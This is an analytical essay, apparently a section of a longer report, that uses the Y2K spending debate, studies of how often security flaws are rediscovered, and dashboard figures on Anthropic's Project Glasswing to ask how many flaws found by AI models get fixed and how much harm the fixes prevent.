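Quiggin attributes the Y2K spending to managers' incentive to avoid blame. A manager who recommended waiting would earn little credit for the savings and could lose a lawsuit if anything broke. Nobody was likely to punish a manager for spending too much, because a New Year without failures would look like success. If Quiggin is right, we can infer little about the size of the threat from the amount spent.

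### How little did the unprepared do?

Italy is the sceptics' main example. Its official Y2K committee first met in February 1999, and the committee's head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. Gartner told Goodwin that the £1.6 million some critics gave as Italy's spending was only the running cost of the coordination office. Large Italian and Spanish companies had worked on the problem whatever their governments did, according to The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000).

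Thomas cites International Data Corporation figures showing that Italy spent $2.5 billion in 1999, or $97 per telephone line, compared with $195 in the United States. Telephone lines are a crude stand-in for the number of computers. The gap over the whole decade was probably wider, because the United States started earlier. Italy's experience suggests that a rich country could have spent perhaps half as much as the United States, or less, but not that it could have spent nothing. Russia is a better example of low spending, although many organisations there only set their clocks back or switched to manual work, and still had to replace the equipment later.

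Small firms also prepared more than the argument assumes. The UK Government's *Modernising Government in Action* (2000) gives a readiness rate of 86% for small and medium-sized businesses. That figure comes from an October 1999 survey that counted firms that were "on course" as well as those that had finished, so the share that was ready on 1 January 2000 is unknown.

### How few failures did they have?

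Unprepared countries still had some problems. The Senate Special Committee listed court computers that failed in Naples and Venice, a court in Bari that lost its 1999 data, and faults in 20 small Italian towns. In Russia, a boiler pump failed and 8,900 people lost their heating. In South Korea, which sceptics also often name, heating failed in a block of flats and a court summoned people to appear in January 1900. In France, more than 15% of small businesses supposedly had malfunctions. The committee could not verify each incident or confirm that Y2K had caused it.

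None of these was a national emergency, which is enough for Quiggin's argument. US officials said small firms hadn't reported problems because businesses don't report what they fix quickly. Quiggin replies that this shows "fix on failure", or repairing systems only after they fail, working. He has a point, and it also applies to the countries that got through with manual procedures and extra staff.

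The clearest evidence comes from American shops. Willemssen (2000), in *Year 2000 Computing Challenge*, told Congress that over 7,000 small merchants had not updated their credit card software, although the vendor said it had warned users in February 1999. Their systems produced over 470,000 duplicate charges, so the update evidently prevented a real fault for merchants who installed it. Yet more than 5,800 of the merchants had fixed their systems by 19 January, and card companies had corrected most of the charges a week later. Waiting for the failure caused a few weeks of nuisance. It would have been a poor policy for the English laboratory, where the computer kept running and produced wrong answers that looked normal.

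### Benefits to those who did not prepare

The weakest part of the sceptical argument is the assumption that prepared and unprepared organisations were equally vulnerable. Defenders of the spending often say that countries that prepared less also relied less on computers. Quiggin calls this absurd for a country like Italy, and adds that places with older machines should have had more date faults.

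A better reply is that late starters benefited from other people's repairs, an effect economists call a spillover. Once a software company had fixed its product for American customers, Italian customers could use the fixed version too. In 1996, experts expected repairs to cost $1 to $2 per line of code, and more as programmers grew scarce. According to Thomas, automated tools instead cut the cost to a few pennies per line. British Telecommunications told foreign telephone companies which equipment needed work, so they could skip the rest.

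Quiggin gives two answers to the argument that repairs made elsewhere removed the danger. The first is that they could not have done so if the danger lay in huge numbers of individual devices that somebody had to check one by one. This works for embedded chips but not for software that thousands of customers share. The second is that if copying others was so cheap, Australia should have done the same. That is good advice for a single country, but not every country could follow it, because somebody had to develop the tools and pay for the first repairs.

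Spillovers can make a successful program look much less effective than it was. Suppose 100 in every 1,000 firms would have had a serious Y2K failure if nobody had repaired anything. With the program, 10 in every 1,000 firms that prepared have one, compared with 30 in every 1,000 that didn't, because the unprepared firms received corrected software from their suppliers. Comparing the two groups suggests that the program prevented 20 failures per 1,000 firms, when it prevented 90 per 1,000 among firms that prepared and 70 per 1,000 among those that didn't. Evaluating Project Glasswing involves the same difficulty, because a partner that fixes a flaw in its product sends the fix to customers who never had access to the model.

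### Faults found before the date

Engineers could see what unrepaired machines would do by setting their clocks forward. When Chrysler did this at an assembly plant in 1997, the security system locked everyone in or out and the time clocks stopped working. A Swedish nuclear utility tried it in 1998, and the reactor's computers shut the reactor down. Thomas also reports that the British army's Rapier anti-aircraft missile would not have fired.

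These tests come close to showing what would have happened without the repairs, because they ran the unrepaired systems with the new date. They don't show what people would have done next. Chrysler's staff would have found a way to open the doors. A reactor that shuts itself down has also failed safely. Thomas, who had led Deloitte's international Y2K consulting, also chose the memorable examples.

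A count of everything an organisation tested is more informative than a list of the worst faults it found. The food company Kraft checked 832 industrial controllers. About 83 used dates, and about three of those (4%) had a fault. According to the Senate Special Committee, the forecast failure rate for embedded chips fell from 2–3% in early 1999 to 0.001% by the end of the year. Large custom-built systems needed repairs much more often. Britain's Ministry of Defence had about 1,700 critical systems, of which 35% needed fixing and 18% needed major work.

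The two sides were therefore largely right about different machines. In *Y2K*, written 25 years later, Quiggin accepts that big organisations with critical systems had good reason to repair them, and complains mainly about the effort spent on microwave ovens, fax machines and small offices. Nobody knows what share of the total went to each kind of work, so nobody can say how much was wasted.

Confirming that a fault was real does not show that repairing it was worth the money. Britain's tax authority spent £30 million on its Y2K work, and the UK Government estimated that a failure of its collection systems could have cost up to ten times as much. At that upper figure, the work paid for itself if it reduced the chance of such a failure by at least 10 percentage points. The government did not publish an estimate of that reduction alongside the costs.

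### What a quiet outcome can tell us

In *What Is Today's Most Important Unreported Story?*, Arthur (2000) tells a parable about a German town that hires rat preventers at great expense before the year 1000. No rats appear, and the city fathers complain that they paid for nothing. They may be right, but they can't tell from the absence of rats alone, because there would be no rats whether the preventers had worked or none had been coming.

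Official reviews of Y2K often made the opposite mistake. The National Audit Office's *The Millennium Threat* (1999) recorded the government's aim as "no material disruption" to essential public services. After the date passed, ministers noted that there had been none and concluded that the work had succeeded. The US senators were more careful in one respect, because they defended the spending on the evidence available in 1998 and early 1999. Such evidence can justify the spending, as it can justify buying insurance, without showing that the work prevented much. In both countries, the reviewers had also spent years urging people to act.

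The strength of each kind of evidence depends on how likely it would be under each explanation. These probabilities are invented:

| Observation | If the threat was serious and repairs worked | If the threat was exaggerated | Which explanation gains, and by how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few failures among the prepared | 80% | 95% | Exaggerated, 1.2 times |
| Few failures among the unprepared, with no spillovers | 20% | 90% | Exaggerated, 4.5 times |
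| Few failures among the unprepared, with large spillovers | 60% | 90% | Exaggerated, 1.5 times |
| Tests often reveal serious faults in unrepaired systems | 50% | 5% | Serious, 10 times |

Someone who began with even odds would hardly change their mind after a quiet New Year in a country that had repaired everything. They would learn much more from a comparison group that had done nothing, from tests on unrepaired machines, or from failures among people who had skipped the update. Such evidence was easy to collect in 2000, but Quiggin found almost no serious peer-reviewed research on the costs and benefits.

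### How attacks differ from date faults

Y2K was easier to judge than a campaign against AI-enabled attacks, because it had a fixed date and no adversary. Engineers could set a clock forward and see what would happen to every similar machine on a known day. Security researchers can show that an attack is possible by building a working exploit, but whether anyone would have carried it out depends on what attackers can find and what they want.

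Because Y2K had a fixed date, people also knew when to look for failures. Gartner expected some problems to linger until 2003, but by the spring of 2000 it was clear that there would be no catastrophe. Attackers gain access to new AI models gradually and at unannounced times, so a few quiet months may only mean that they don't have the capability yet.

Spillovers from a fix can also be harmful. Announcing a security fix can put unpatched machines at greater risk, whereas announcing a Y2K repair could not make an unrepaired cash register more likely to fail. Waiting for a failure is also riskier in security than it was with Y2K. The merchants who charged their customers twice could refund the money within weeks, but a hospital can't take back patient records that a thief has copied.

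## Would attackers have found the same flaws?

The date that triggered the Y2K bug was certain to arrive, but an unrepaired security flaw causes harm only if an attacker finds and uses it. If a defender had missed a flaw that nobody else knew about, an attacker might have found it, another defender might have found and reported it, or it might have stayed unnoticed until the software went out of use. Fixing the flaw prevents an attack only in the first case, and only if the attacker would have used it. The value of a head start therefore depends on how likely attackers are to rediscover the flaws that defenders find, which is one of the least certain factors in the formula for attacks prevented.

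### Rescorla's case against looking for flaws

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Eric Rescorla argued that there was little evidence that finding and publishing flaws made anyone safer. He imagined a researcher who is the first to find a flaw in a widely used program. If the researcher reports it, the maker publishes a fix and a notice describing the flaw, and attackers who read the notice break into the machines of the many users who are slow to install the fix. If the researcher keeps quiet, nobody exploits the flaw unless someone else finds it. An attacker who finds it can use it secretly until a victim notices. The maker then publishes a fix, and other attackers break into machines that don't have it yet, just as they would have after the researcher's report.

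Let p be the chance of rediscovery. Rescorla assumes the worst case, in which the second finder is always an attacker. Publishing then lowers the expected cost only if

p × (cost of secret attacks + cost of public attacks) > cost of public attacks

If the two costs are equal, p has to be above 50%. If p is 10%, the secret attacks have to cost more than nine times as much as the public ones.

To estimate p, Rescorla assumed that people find flaws in random order. The chance that someone finds a particular flaw is then at most the share of all flaws that people ever find. Nobody knows how many flaws a program has, but if the number is limited, each discovery leaves fewer to find, and the rate of discovery in an old program should fall. If the rate stays constant, the number of flaws is effectively unlimited and p is close to zero.

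Rescorla looked in a US government database for a decline in the rate at which flaws were found. He found no clear trend in Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 or Red Hat Linux 7.0. When he grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. Pooling all the data, which he thought exaggerated the decline, implied that half of the flaws are found in about three years.

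Even on that curve, Rescorla saw no net benefit from publishing flaws. If attackers will find every flaw eventually, publishing one now brings forward attacks that would otherwise come later, and people generally prefer a later loss to an earlier one. If they discount future losses by 3% a year, publishing is worthwhile only if discovery by an attacker would do at least 12% more damage than publication. At a discount rate of 12%, it would have to do at least 52% more. Rescorla thought even 10% more damage was unlikely, because victims would soon notice widespread secret attacks, whereas users take months to install fixes.

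Rescorla didn't claim to have proved that looking for flaws was useless, and he named conditions that would change the answer. Automatic updates would reduce the harm from public attacks, as would fixing a flaw without announcing it, which some Glasswing partners could do in their own products. But he noted that publication does more harm when attackers can quickly turn a notice or patch into an attack, which AI models now help them do.

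Rescorla also acknowledged that assuming flaws are found in random order weakened the case for looking for them. If everyone tends to find the same flaws first, someone else will soon find a flaw that a researcher keeps quiet about. Thor Lancelot Simon (2004) raised this objection on a cryptography mailing list, writing that in his long experience other people were likely to find the bugs he found. Rescorla agreed that the amount of rediscovery was an open question, but he asked why obvious errors survive for years in popular programs if two people checking the same code find the same bugs.

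### Does the supply of flaws run down?

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter answered Rescorla with better data on a single operating system, OpenBSD. Its developers had long made security a priority, so if the supply of flaws wasn't shrinking there, it probably wasn't shrinking elsewhere. Its full code history is also public, so Ozment and Schechter could trace when each flaw was introduced, while Rescorla had to rely on a database's list of affected versions.

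A study of OpenBSD followed the flaws already present in a version from May 1998 for seven and a half years. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. The decline was slow, and half of the flaws took at least 2.6 years to be found. A statistical model estimated that the 87 old flaws found by the end were 67.6% of the total, which would leave about 42. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years, added nine years of data on Firefox, and found that both programs became less vulnerable.

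Fewer reports can also mean that fewer people are looking, and Ozment and Schechter had no record of how much effort people put into the search. Their estimate of the remaining flaws depends on the search methods of the time. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found was in the code for nearly the whole study period, but nobody found it then or in the two decades afterwards. A better tool can find flaws that earlier searchers would never have found, so the number of findable flaws may rise again after falling.

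The OpenBSD result is strong evidence against the version of Rescorla's argument that assumes an endless supply of flaws and a p close to zero. It doesn't show whether fixing flaws prevents more attacks than publication provokes, which depends on how large p is.

### Two measurements of rediscovery

Two research teams directly estimated how often flaws are rediscovered in 2017 studies. For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) got access to a private group's collection of over 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016. Each exploit used a flaw that was not public when the group acquired it. Ablon and Bogart checked which of these flaws other people had since found and made public.

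Over the whole 14 years, about 40% had become public this way. A group that keeps secret flaws would regularly discard any that became public, so Ablon and Bogart also calculated what share of the remaining secrets became public in a typical period. The median was 5.76% for a year and 0.87% for 90 days.

Another result in the same report implies a higher yearly rate. For 127 of the exploits, Ablon and Bogart estimated an average life of 6.9 years before an outsider found the flaw, assuming a constant chance of discovery. That gives a chance of discovery within a year of 1 − e^(−1/6.9), or about 13.5%. The usual figure of 6% a year comes from a different subset of the exploits and is a median, which gives little weight to a few years with many discoveries. It may therefore be at the low end of what the data support.

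A life of 6.9 years also casts doubt on Rescorla's view that attackers can't keep a flaw to themselves for long. He cited a claim that secrets last about a month. Some of these exploits may never have been used, but an attacker who can use a flaw for years could do far more damage in secret than Rescorla allowed for.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used software makers' records of reported flaws. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two parties had reported it. They looked only at flaws rated high or critical, except in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, for which they also included medium-severity flaws.

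| Software | Flaws | Found by more than one party | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| Total | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These are the revised figures from October 2017. The July rates for Chrome and Firefox were about three percentage points higher, partly because some of the Chrome "duplicates" were repeat reports from the same person or from Google's automated testing system.

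When other people rediscovered a flaw, they usually did so quickly. Within three months of the first report, others had also reported 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android flaws. RAND's figure for 90 days was under 1%.

Much of this gap probably comes from who was searching and why. The private group in the RAND study collected flaws that were useful for attacks. Ablon and Bogart suggest that such groups differ from people who publish their finds in the flaws they look for and the techniques they use. People who report flaws in Chrome or Android often want a reward from the maker, and many of them run similar tools on the same code.

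Both methods also miss cases. If a second secretive group found one of the flaws in the RAND collection and told nobody, the flaw still counted as undiscovered. Herr and colleagues could see a second report only if it arrived before the fix, because people have little reason to report a flaw that the maker has already fixed. Records can also be incomplete. Two teams found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's own list credits only one.

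Neither study measured the chance that an attacker finds a flaw a defender has already found, which is the chance that matters most for Glasswing. RAND came close to measuring the reverse, the chance that a defender finds a flaw an attacker already knows. Suppose attackers secretly know of 200 flaws in some software, defenders find 1,000, and 12 are on both lists. Defenders have found 6% of the flaws attackers know, but attackers have found 1.2% of the flaws defenders know. Someone who used the 6% to estimate what share of the defenders' fixes had stopped an attacker would get an answer five times too high.

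Outsiders rarely see what attackers have, but they did when a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency. Herr and colleagues count five serious flaws in the leak, only one of which had already been found in use and patched. That is 20%, but five flaws from an unknown total are too few to rely on.

### When both sides search with AI

Both 2017 studies describe people searching by hand or with tools such as fuzzers. AI could make rediscovery more common by letting attackers search far more code and by leading different searchers to the same flaws.

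Suppose a program has 10,000 flaws and attackers find 200 of them at random. They then have a 2% chance of finding any given flaw. If AI lets them find 2,000, the chance rises to 20%. If all 2,000 come from the 3,000 flaws that are easiest for AI models to detect, and defenders' models detect flaws from the same group, attackers have about a 67% chance of finding any given flaw that defenders find.

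Ablon and Bogart warned that searchers using the same techniques could find many of the same flaws, even deeply buried ones. Models may well search in similar ways. If two similar models rank a program's files the way Anthropic has Mythos Preview do, they will probably start with many of the same files.

The comparisons by Fort and Cloudflare suggest that weaker models can find many of the simpler flaws that Mythos Preview finds but miss subtler ones, although Fort had shown his models where to look. Firefox provides another comparison. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) recount in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, later credited Mythos Preview with 271 bugs fixed in a single version. Much of what Mythos Preview found was evidently new to Mozilla despite the earlier search. But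 Mozilla had also built an elaborate system for running the model and checking its results, so the model alone may not explain the difference.

If weaker models miss most of what Mythos Preview finds, attackers will rediscover few of those flaws until they get a comparable model, and may then rediscover many quickly. A low rediscovery rate during the head start would therefore be a poor guide to the rate afterwards. None of these comparisons measures the share of findings that two models, or two runs of the same model, have in common across a whole program.

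### Glasswing's duplicate findings

Anthropic publishes a ledger of the flaws its models have found in open-source software, and marks some entries as duplicates. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 2 duplicates among 26,153 findings in early September. By 2 November there were 1,670 among 37,966, according to the table in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), although the text gives 1,654. Garrity wrote both articles for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about flaws. He had predicted a rise, and he attributes it to delay, because the longer a finding waits, the more likely somebody else is to find and fix the flaw first.

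Duplicates are 4.4% of all findings, but the ledger's status labels cover only the 7,349 findings that Anthropic had made public. Duplicates are 23% of those, close to the rate that Herr and colleagues found for Android.

Bookkeeping probably explains part of the jump. Between the two counts, the ledger gained 4,613 public findings and 1,668 duplicates, or 36 duplicates for every 100 new public findings. Before that, fewer than 1 in 1,000 public findings had been marked as duplicates. Rediscovery is unlikely to have increased that much in eight weeks. Anthropic updates the ledger in large, infrequent batches, so its staff may have gone through months of older findings at once. They may also have started using the label more broadly. Some duplicates may be repeat reports of the same flaw by Anthropic's own models, like those from Google's testing system.

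Even a genuine duplicate doesn't show that an attacker knew about the flaw. Anthropic can usually learn of other finders only if they reported, published or fixed the flaw, and attackers have good reason to keep quiet. Most of the finders it learns of are therefore probably maintainers, independent researchers or companies with their own AI search programs.

It would help to know which tools the other finders used. If they also had Mythos Preview, the duplicates are weak evidence of what people without it could find. If they used public models, attackers could have found the same flaws with those models, which makes fixing the flaws more valuable. But the maintainers would also have heard about those flaws without Anthropic's help, so Glasswing deserves less credit for the fixes.

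Garrity's September article has a smaller but more informative number, the 18 of 2,736 public findings that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic's reports can't have caused those fixes. Even these may not all be rediscoveries, because programmers sometimes remove a flaw by accident when they rewrite old code. Ablon and Bogart found enough such cases in the RAND collection to give them their own category.

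## How many of the flaws found were fixed, and how quickly?

Finding a flaw before attackers do helps only if the software's maker then fixes it. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard that tracks the flaws its models find in open-source software, from unconfirmed candidate to fix, and a ledger that lists each flaw it has reported or plans to report. On 2 November, seven months into Project Glasswing, the fix rate calculated from these records was 0.6%, 4% or 12%, depending on which counts one uses.

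### From candidate finding to fix

The dashboard gave these totals on two dates:

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by people | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers directly | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| All reports | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

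The day after the May version of the page appeared, Coopersmith (2026) quoted its main totals in a post to a security mailing list, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Anthropic has since replaced that version.

Most candidates are still waiting for review. Six outside security firms try to reproduce the candidates they receive, judge how serious each one is and write reports for the maintainers. By November they had reviewed about 17% of all candidates. Anthropic sends other findings directly to maintainers without this check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for them. These direct reports made up 63% of all reports in November.

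The firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws by then, but maintainers had received only 1,862 reports by that route. Duplicates and flaws that others had already reported account for part of the gap. Anthropic also says it has lacked the capacity to report many confirmed flaws, so some of the delay occurs before maintainers learn of them.

Anthropic counts a flaw as fixed once the maintainers have released a fix, whether or not users have installed it. The dashboard also gives a total of 733 CVE entries and other public notices, but this is a poor measure of fixes because maintainers can fix a flaw without publishing a notice, or publish one before they have a fix. Notices also don't match findings one to one. One notice for the remote-desktop program FreeRDP covers three findings, and one finding in the encryption library wolfSSL has two CVE entries.

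Maintainers fixed a much larger share of serious flaws than of others. By 22 May they had fixed 75 of about 530 reported flaws rated high or critical, or 14%. Subtracting these from that day's totals leaves 22 fixes among the other 1,066 reports, or 2%. The overall fix rate depends heavily on how many minor flaws Anthropic reports, so it could fall even if maintainers neglected nothing dangerous.

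### Three fix rates

| Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 217 ÷ 37,966 | 0.6% | What share of everything the models flagged has the status "fixed" in the ledger? |
| 217 ÷ 5,087 | 4% | What share of the reported flaws has that status? |
| 629 ÷ 5,087 | 12% | For what share of the reported flaws have maintainers released a fix? |

The 0.6% fairly indicates how little of the models' raw output had led to a recorded repair. It provides almost no information about how maintainers responded, because they had received only 13% of the candidates.

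The 4% is probably too low. Only 217 of the 629 fixes have the ledger status "fixed", and it is unclear why, because the glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) doesn't define that status. But according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 4,866 entries were marked as reported. Adding the 217 makes 5,083, almost exactly the total number of reports, so the other 412 fixes are probably among the entries still marked as reported.

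That leaves 12% as the best estimate of the share of reported flaws that were fixed, although the denominator has changed. In October Anthropic said it had sent maintainers nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports, but the November dashboard shows only 3,225. Anthropic says it stopped counting reports that duplicated its other findings, along with some it had withdrawn. Counting all 1,654 duplicates would lower the rate to about 9%. Excluding them makes sense when counting flaws, since one fix resolves both reports, but maintainers still had to deal with the extra reports.

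Maintainers will eventually fix more than 12%, because some of the reports were only days old. But even if all 629 fixes were for the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of them after at least 164 days. The true share could be higher only if Anthropic later struck out many of the May reports or has missed fixes that maintainers released quietly.

### The dispute with VulnCheck

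VulnCheck compared the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings and called the result "a staggering failure". It added that Anthropic had recorded nearly 12,000 new findings since September but only 15 new fixes. Both companies have an interest in the answer. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and its article ends with an advertisement for its own products, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*. Anthropic runs the program and decides what to count.

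Cornelißen checked VulnCheck's figures against the dashboard and found that they were accurate but that VulnCheck had partly misread them, mainly by using 217 fixes instead of 629. The 217 figure also seems too low, since VulnCheck itself found 442 CVE entries that credit Anthropic. Some of these may be for flaws that maintainers have not fixed, or that Anthropic's staff found outside the program. Still, the 15 new fixes in two months may reflect slow record-keeping as much as slow repair.

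VulnCheck misread two other parts of the ledger. It took the growing number of duplicates as a sign that other people had found the flaws first, but Anthropic uses that label for repeats among its own findings. It also described all 7,349 entries as "made public", but an entry shows only a hash and a date until Anthropic notifies the maintainer, and the project's name appears only when the disclosure period ends.

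VulnCheck has a stronger case when it questions Anthropic's count of 94.2% of reviewed findings as true positives. That figure includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because an attacker could hardly ever reach the faulty code. Anthropic also prioritizes findings that look serious for review, so the rate may not hold for the other 31,590 candidates.

The dashboard's severity figures have a similar problem. The outside firms gave the same severity rating as the model for 88% of 1,868 findings in the ledger, and they confirmed 96% of its high or critical ratings as high or critical. In May, they had confirmed only 62%. The model may have improved, but the main reason for the increase is probably that findings the firms downgrade are less likely to be reported, and so to enter the ledger. Cornelißen cites an analysis, quoted by VulnCheck, in which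 Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

The main reply to VulnCheck is that neither it nor the dashboard counts fixes that Glasswing partners make in their own products. These could easily outnumber the open-source fixes. Partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May, and Anthropic has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Anthropic's reporting also leaves out some open-source work. The nonprofit Apache Software Foundation used Mythos 5 to scan 230 of its code repositories in three days in August, and its *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes staff passing the results to the projects through the foundation's own channels.

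The reply is correct, but we still don't know how many flaws the partners fixed. Anthropic reports that Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, but not how many Cloudflare fixed. An internal "security issue" may also be much smaller than a flaw in software that millions of people use. The partners' fixes are a good reason not to call Glasswing a failure based on 217 or 629 fixes, but they are not evidence of success until the partners publish totals.

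### What maintainers did with the reports

The 271 Firefox fixes that Anthropic credits to Mozilla's testing of Mythos Preview are the most impressive published result. Mozilla employs its own engineers and decides when to release new versions, so the fixes didn't depend on persuading volunteers to do the work. But 271 includes only the successes, and calculating a fix rate would also require the number of findings that Mozilla rejected or postponed.

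The curl project had a very different experience. Its maintainers develop a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. In May, they spent hours checking five Mythos Preview findings described as confirmed, and were left with one low-severity flaw. In late October, they signed up for a new Anthropic service, and on 5 November an automated email arrived with 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. The model had rated one of the vulnerabilities medium and the other 44 low. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdict on the 45:

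| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

In an interim count reported by VulnCheck, the maintainers had confirmed six of 34 reports as vulnerabilities and decided that 19 were not. The final tally has a lower share of vulnerabilities, 11%, but 41 of the 45 reports identified something that needed fixing. Stenberg, who leads the project, concludes that the reports were of high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. The share of vulnerabilities was below the average for reports to curl in 2026, and the share of ordinary bugs was 80%, compared with about 43% earlier in the year. Part of the difference arose because curl had recently raised its bar for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability.

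The reports also took a lot of work. Stenberg found them far too long, and although some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, maintainers more often had to write the fix themselves. By 18 November, after 13 days, they had fixed 30 of the 41 problems. That is fast, but Stenberg describes the problems as more theoretical than those users run into, which in many cases makes them less important. He may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

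On 8 October, Anthropic opened OSS Scanner, an opt-in service that finds vulnerabilities in open-source software. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that Anthropic had over 29,000 candidate flaws and had reviewed only about 6,000. Projects that join get the model's reports without human review. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* says the service is for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. The condition is sensible, but it means the service does least for projects that already have a backlog of reports.

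Anthropic's own test of an early version gave much better results than curl's. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, reports that professional testers examined 97 findings rated high or critical in 48 projects. They judged that 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid. The results are compatible because the testers examined findings the model had rated as serious, while almost all of those curl received were minor. The testers also didn't have to maintain the software afterwards. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL, which does have to maintain its software, said that Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better.

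Because OSS Scanner leaves the checking to maintainers, it will probably raise the number of reports faster than the number of fixes. The share of reported flaws that get fixed could then fall even as more flaws are fixed, so a comparison of November with the following spring would need to separate the scanner's reports from the reviewed ones.

Cornelißen attributes low fix rates to sending reports in bulk without enough checking. In his own AI bug search, he checks every finding and supplies proof before reporting it. He has reported 120 findings to 15 open-source projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. But his average of 8 reports per project is close to Anthropic's, which is about 7.5 (5,087 reports to 680 projects). Better checking may explain his higher fix rate, but so may easier bugs, older reports, or maintainers who were receiving fewer reports from other sources.

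### Why "two weeks to patch" misleads

In May, Anthropic wrote that serious bugs found by Mythos Preview take two weeks to patch on average. At the time, only about 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported had been patched, and the average can only cover those. Such an average is weighted toward quick repairs at first, because a flaw that takes six months to fix isn't counted until six months after it is reported, and a flaw that is never fixed isn't counted at all.

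Survival analysis is a set of methods for this problem. Medical researchers use it to estimate how long patients live when many are still alive at the end of a study. Here, a flaw "survives" until the software's maker releases a fix, and the analysis counts a flaw that is still open as having survived at least as long as it has been tracked.

Take ten invented flaws. Makers have fixed four of them, after 5, 10, 15 and 26 days, which is an average of exactly two weeks. The other six are still open, and 8, 20, 30, 60, 60 and 90 days have passed since their makers received the reports. The Kaplan–Meier method, the standard way to estimate a survival curve, looks at each day on which a fix appeared. It divides the number of fixes by the number of flaws known to have been open just before, and reduces the share still open by that fraction:

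| Days after report | Known to be open just before | Fixed | Estimated share still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 10 | 8 | 1 | 90% × 7/8 = 79% |
| 15 | 7 | 1 | 79% × 6/7 = 68% |
| 26 | 5 | 1 | 68% × 4/5 = 54% |

Only eight flaws count at day 10. The count excludes one that already has a fix and one that was reported to the maker only 8 days ago, because nobody knows yet whether that second flaw will still be open on day 10. Leaving it out avoids treating a recent report as a failure to fix the flaw.

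The method estimates that makers fix 46% of flaws within 26 days, slightly more than the simple share of four in ten. It puts the median time-to-fix, by which makers have fixed half of the flaws, at over 90 days, although the average for the same ten flaws is two weeks. The later part of the curve is weak evidence because only one flaw has been open for more than 60 days.

Applying the calculation to Glasswing means assuming that maintainers will treat recent reports much as they treated older ones. They may not do so if later reports are less serious or go to busier maintainers. Separate curves for each month, severity and type of report would reveal such changes. Flaws that a maintainer refuses to fix need their own category. Dropping them, like the recent report in the example, would mean assuming that maintainers would have fixed them at the same rate as the rest.

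The measured time to fix a flaw also depends on the starting date. Anthropic's ledger gives the date the model discovered a reported flaw, and a confirmed flaw can wait a long time before anyone reports it. Counting from discovery measures the whole process, including the wait in Anthropic's own queue, while counting from the report measures only the maintainers' part. Anthropic has both dates, so it could publish both curves without revealing any unfixed flaw.

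### Whether the fixes work

A count of fixes can include incomplete ones. Programmers can stop the attack described in a report but leave the underlying mistake in place, and an attacker may then reach it with a slightly different input. Heldt and colleagues tested for this in work published in October 2026. In 92 of 524 tests (about 18%), another exploit succeeded after the first had been stopped.

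That share may not apply to the 629 open-source fixes, which could be better or worse than those in the tests. Readers can't tell from the November dashboard, because Anthropic counts a fix when it appears and doesn't publish how often fixes withstand a second attack. A bad fix can also leave users worse off than a delay would, because attackers learn from the announcement where to look while users think they are safe.

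Patches suggested by a model need the same scrutiny. One of the 45 reports to curl proposed a patch that would have replaced correct code with code containing the vulnerability the report described. The maintainers noticed, but an overworked volunteer might have trusted the patch and applied it. The dashboard would then have counted a fix even though the patch had introduced a vulnerability.

### Known flaws waiting for repair

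The number of reported but unfixed flaws (reports minus fixes) roughly tripled, from 1,499 in May to 4,458 in November. The firms had also confirmed up to 4,147 flaws that had not yet gone to maintainers as reviewed reports, though that number includes some duplicates.

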